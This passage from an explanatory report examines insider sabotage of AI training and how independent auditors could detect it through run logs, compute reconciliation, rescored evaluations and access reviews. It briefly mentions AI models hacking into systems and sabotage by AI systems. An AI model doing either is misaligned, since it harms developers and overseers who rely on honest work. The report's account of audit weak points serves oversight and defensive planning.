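The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) cover model behavior, such as hacking into systems, and don't mention staff misconduct. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. The four layers would still suit insider sabotage fairly well if the companies chose to include it. For example, the board committee could receive the notices of executive overrides.

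The companies' own policies cover insiders unevenly. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". Anthropic acknowledged in a February 2026 risk report that its ASL-3 security standard did not cover "sophisticated insiders". This disclosure is useful because it tells outsiders which threat the company hasn't yet dealt with. Anthropic's scaling policy also has a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", but this concerns sabotage by AI systems.

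None of these laws, codes and policies appears to name sabotage of training by staff as a separate risk. Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting that would fill part of this gap. Developers would tell regulators how they vet people for high-risk jobs, how many employees and contractors have each type of access, and how often staff break security rules. They would put this in a confidential annex, because the details could help a malicious insider. But the guide considers only the harm that insiders do through a company's internal models, so it could miss an engineer who changes a setting by hand.

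### What an outside auditor would need to see

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts verify AI companies' safety and security claims using confidential information. Depending on the purpose of the audit, the experts might examine the inside of the model, the training process, the allocation of computing power and the records of management decisions, and interview staff. The proposal covers security in general, but an auditor looking for insider sabotage could use the same access:

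- **The run.** The auditor compares the signed configuration with the logs, reads the full list of overrides, and chooses which training steps to replay.
- **The research.** The auditor needs the raw logs of every experiment, including abandoned ones, and can use the computing records to check that the list is complete. If the cluster delivered 100 million processor-hours and the listed experiments used 96 million, someone has to account for the other 4 million.
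- **The evaluations.** The auditor recalculates the scores that mattered most from the result of every attempt, and checks who could edit the harness at the time.
- **The controls.** The auditor compares the list of people who have left with the list of active accounts, and interviews junior staff without their managers. An engineer may explain in five minutes that everyone approves everyone else's changes unread.

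Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend that all frontier developers start at the lowest, which matches the best current practice, and that the leading companies aim for the second in the near term. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. The highest level would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two are not yet feasible.

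An insider who sabotages a training run may deceive the company itself, so managers can answer an auditor's every question honestly and still pass on a false test score. Where possible, auditors should therefore collect records directly from the computer systems rather than from the team that prepared the summary.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, since an AI company can change its models and software within days. An audit finished in March is weak evidence about a run that starts in June with new code and new staff. Frequent automated checks would help, such as checking whether anyone has turned off the rule that requires a second reviewer.

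Auditors can become insiders too. An auditor who can read a company's training records would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and one who can alter them could hide sabotage. Auditors should have read-only access, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only on site and only to part of the audit team. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry in either direction.

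The full report should go to the board as well as to executives. If an executive has misused an override, the board may be the only recipient that the executive doesn't control.
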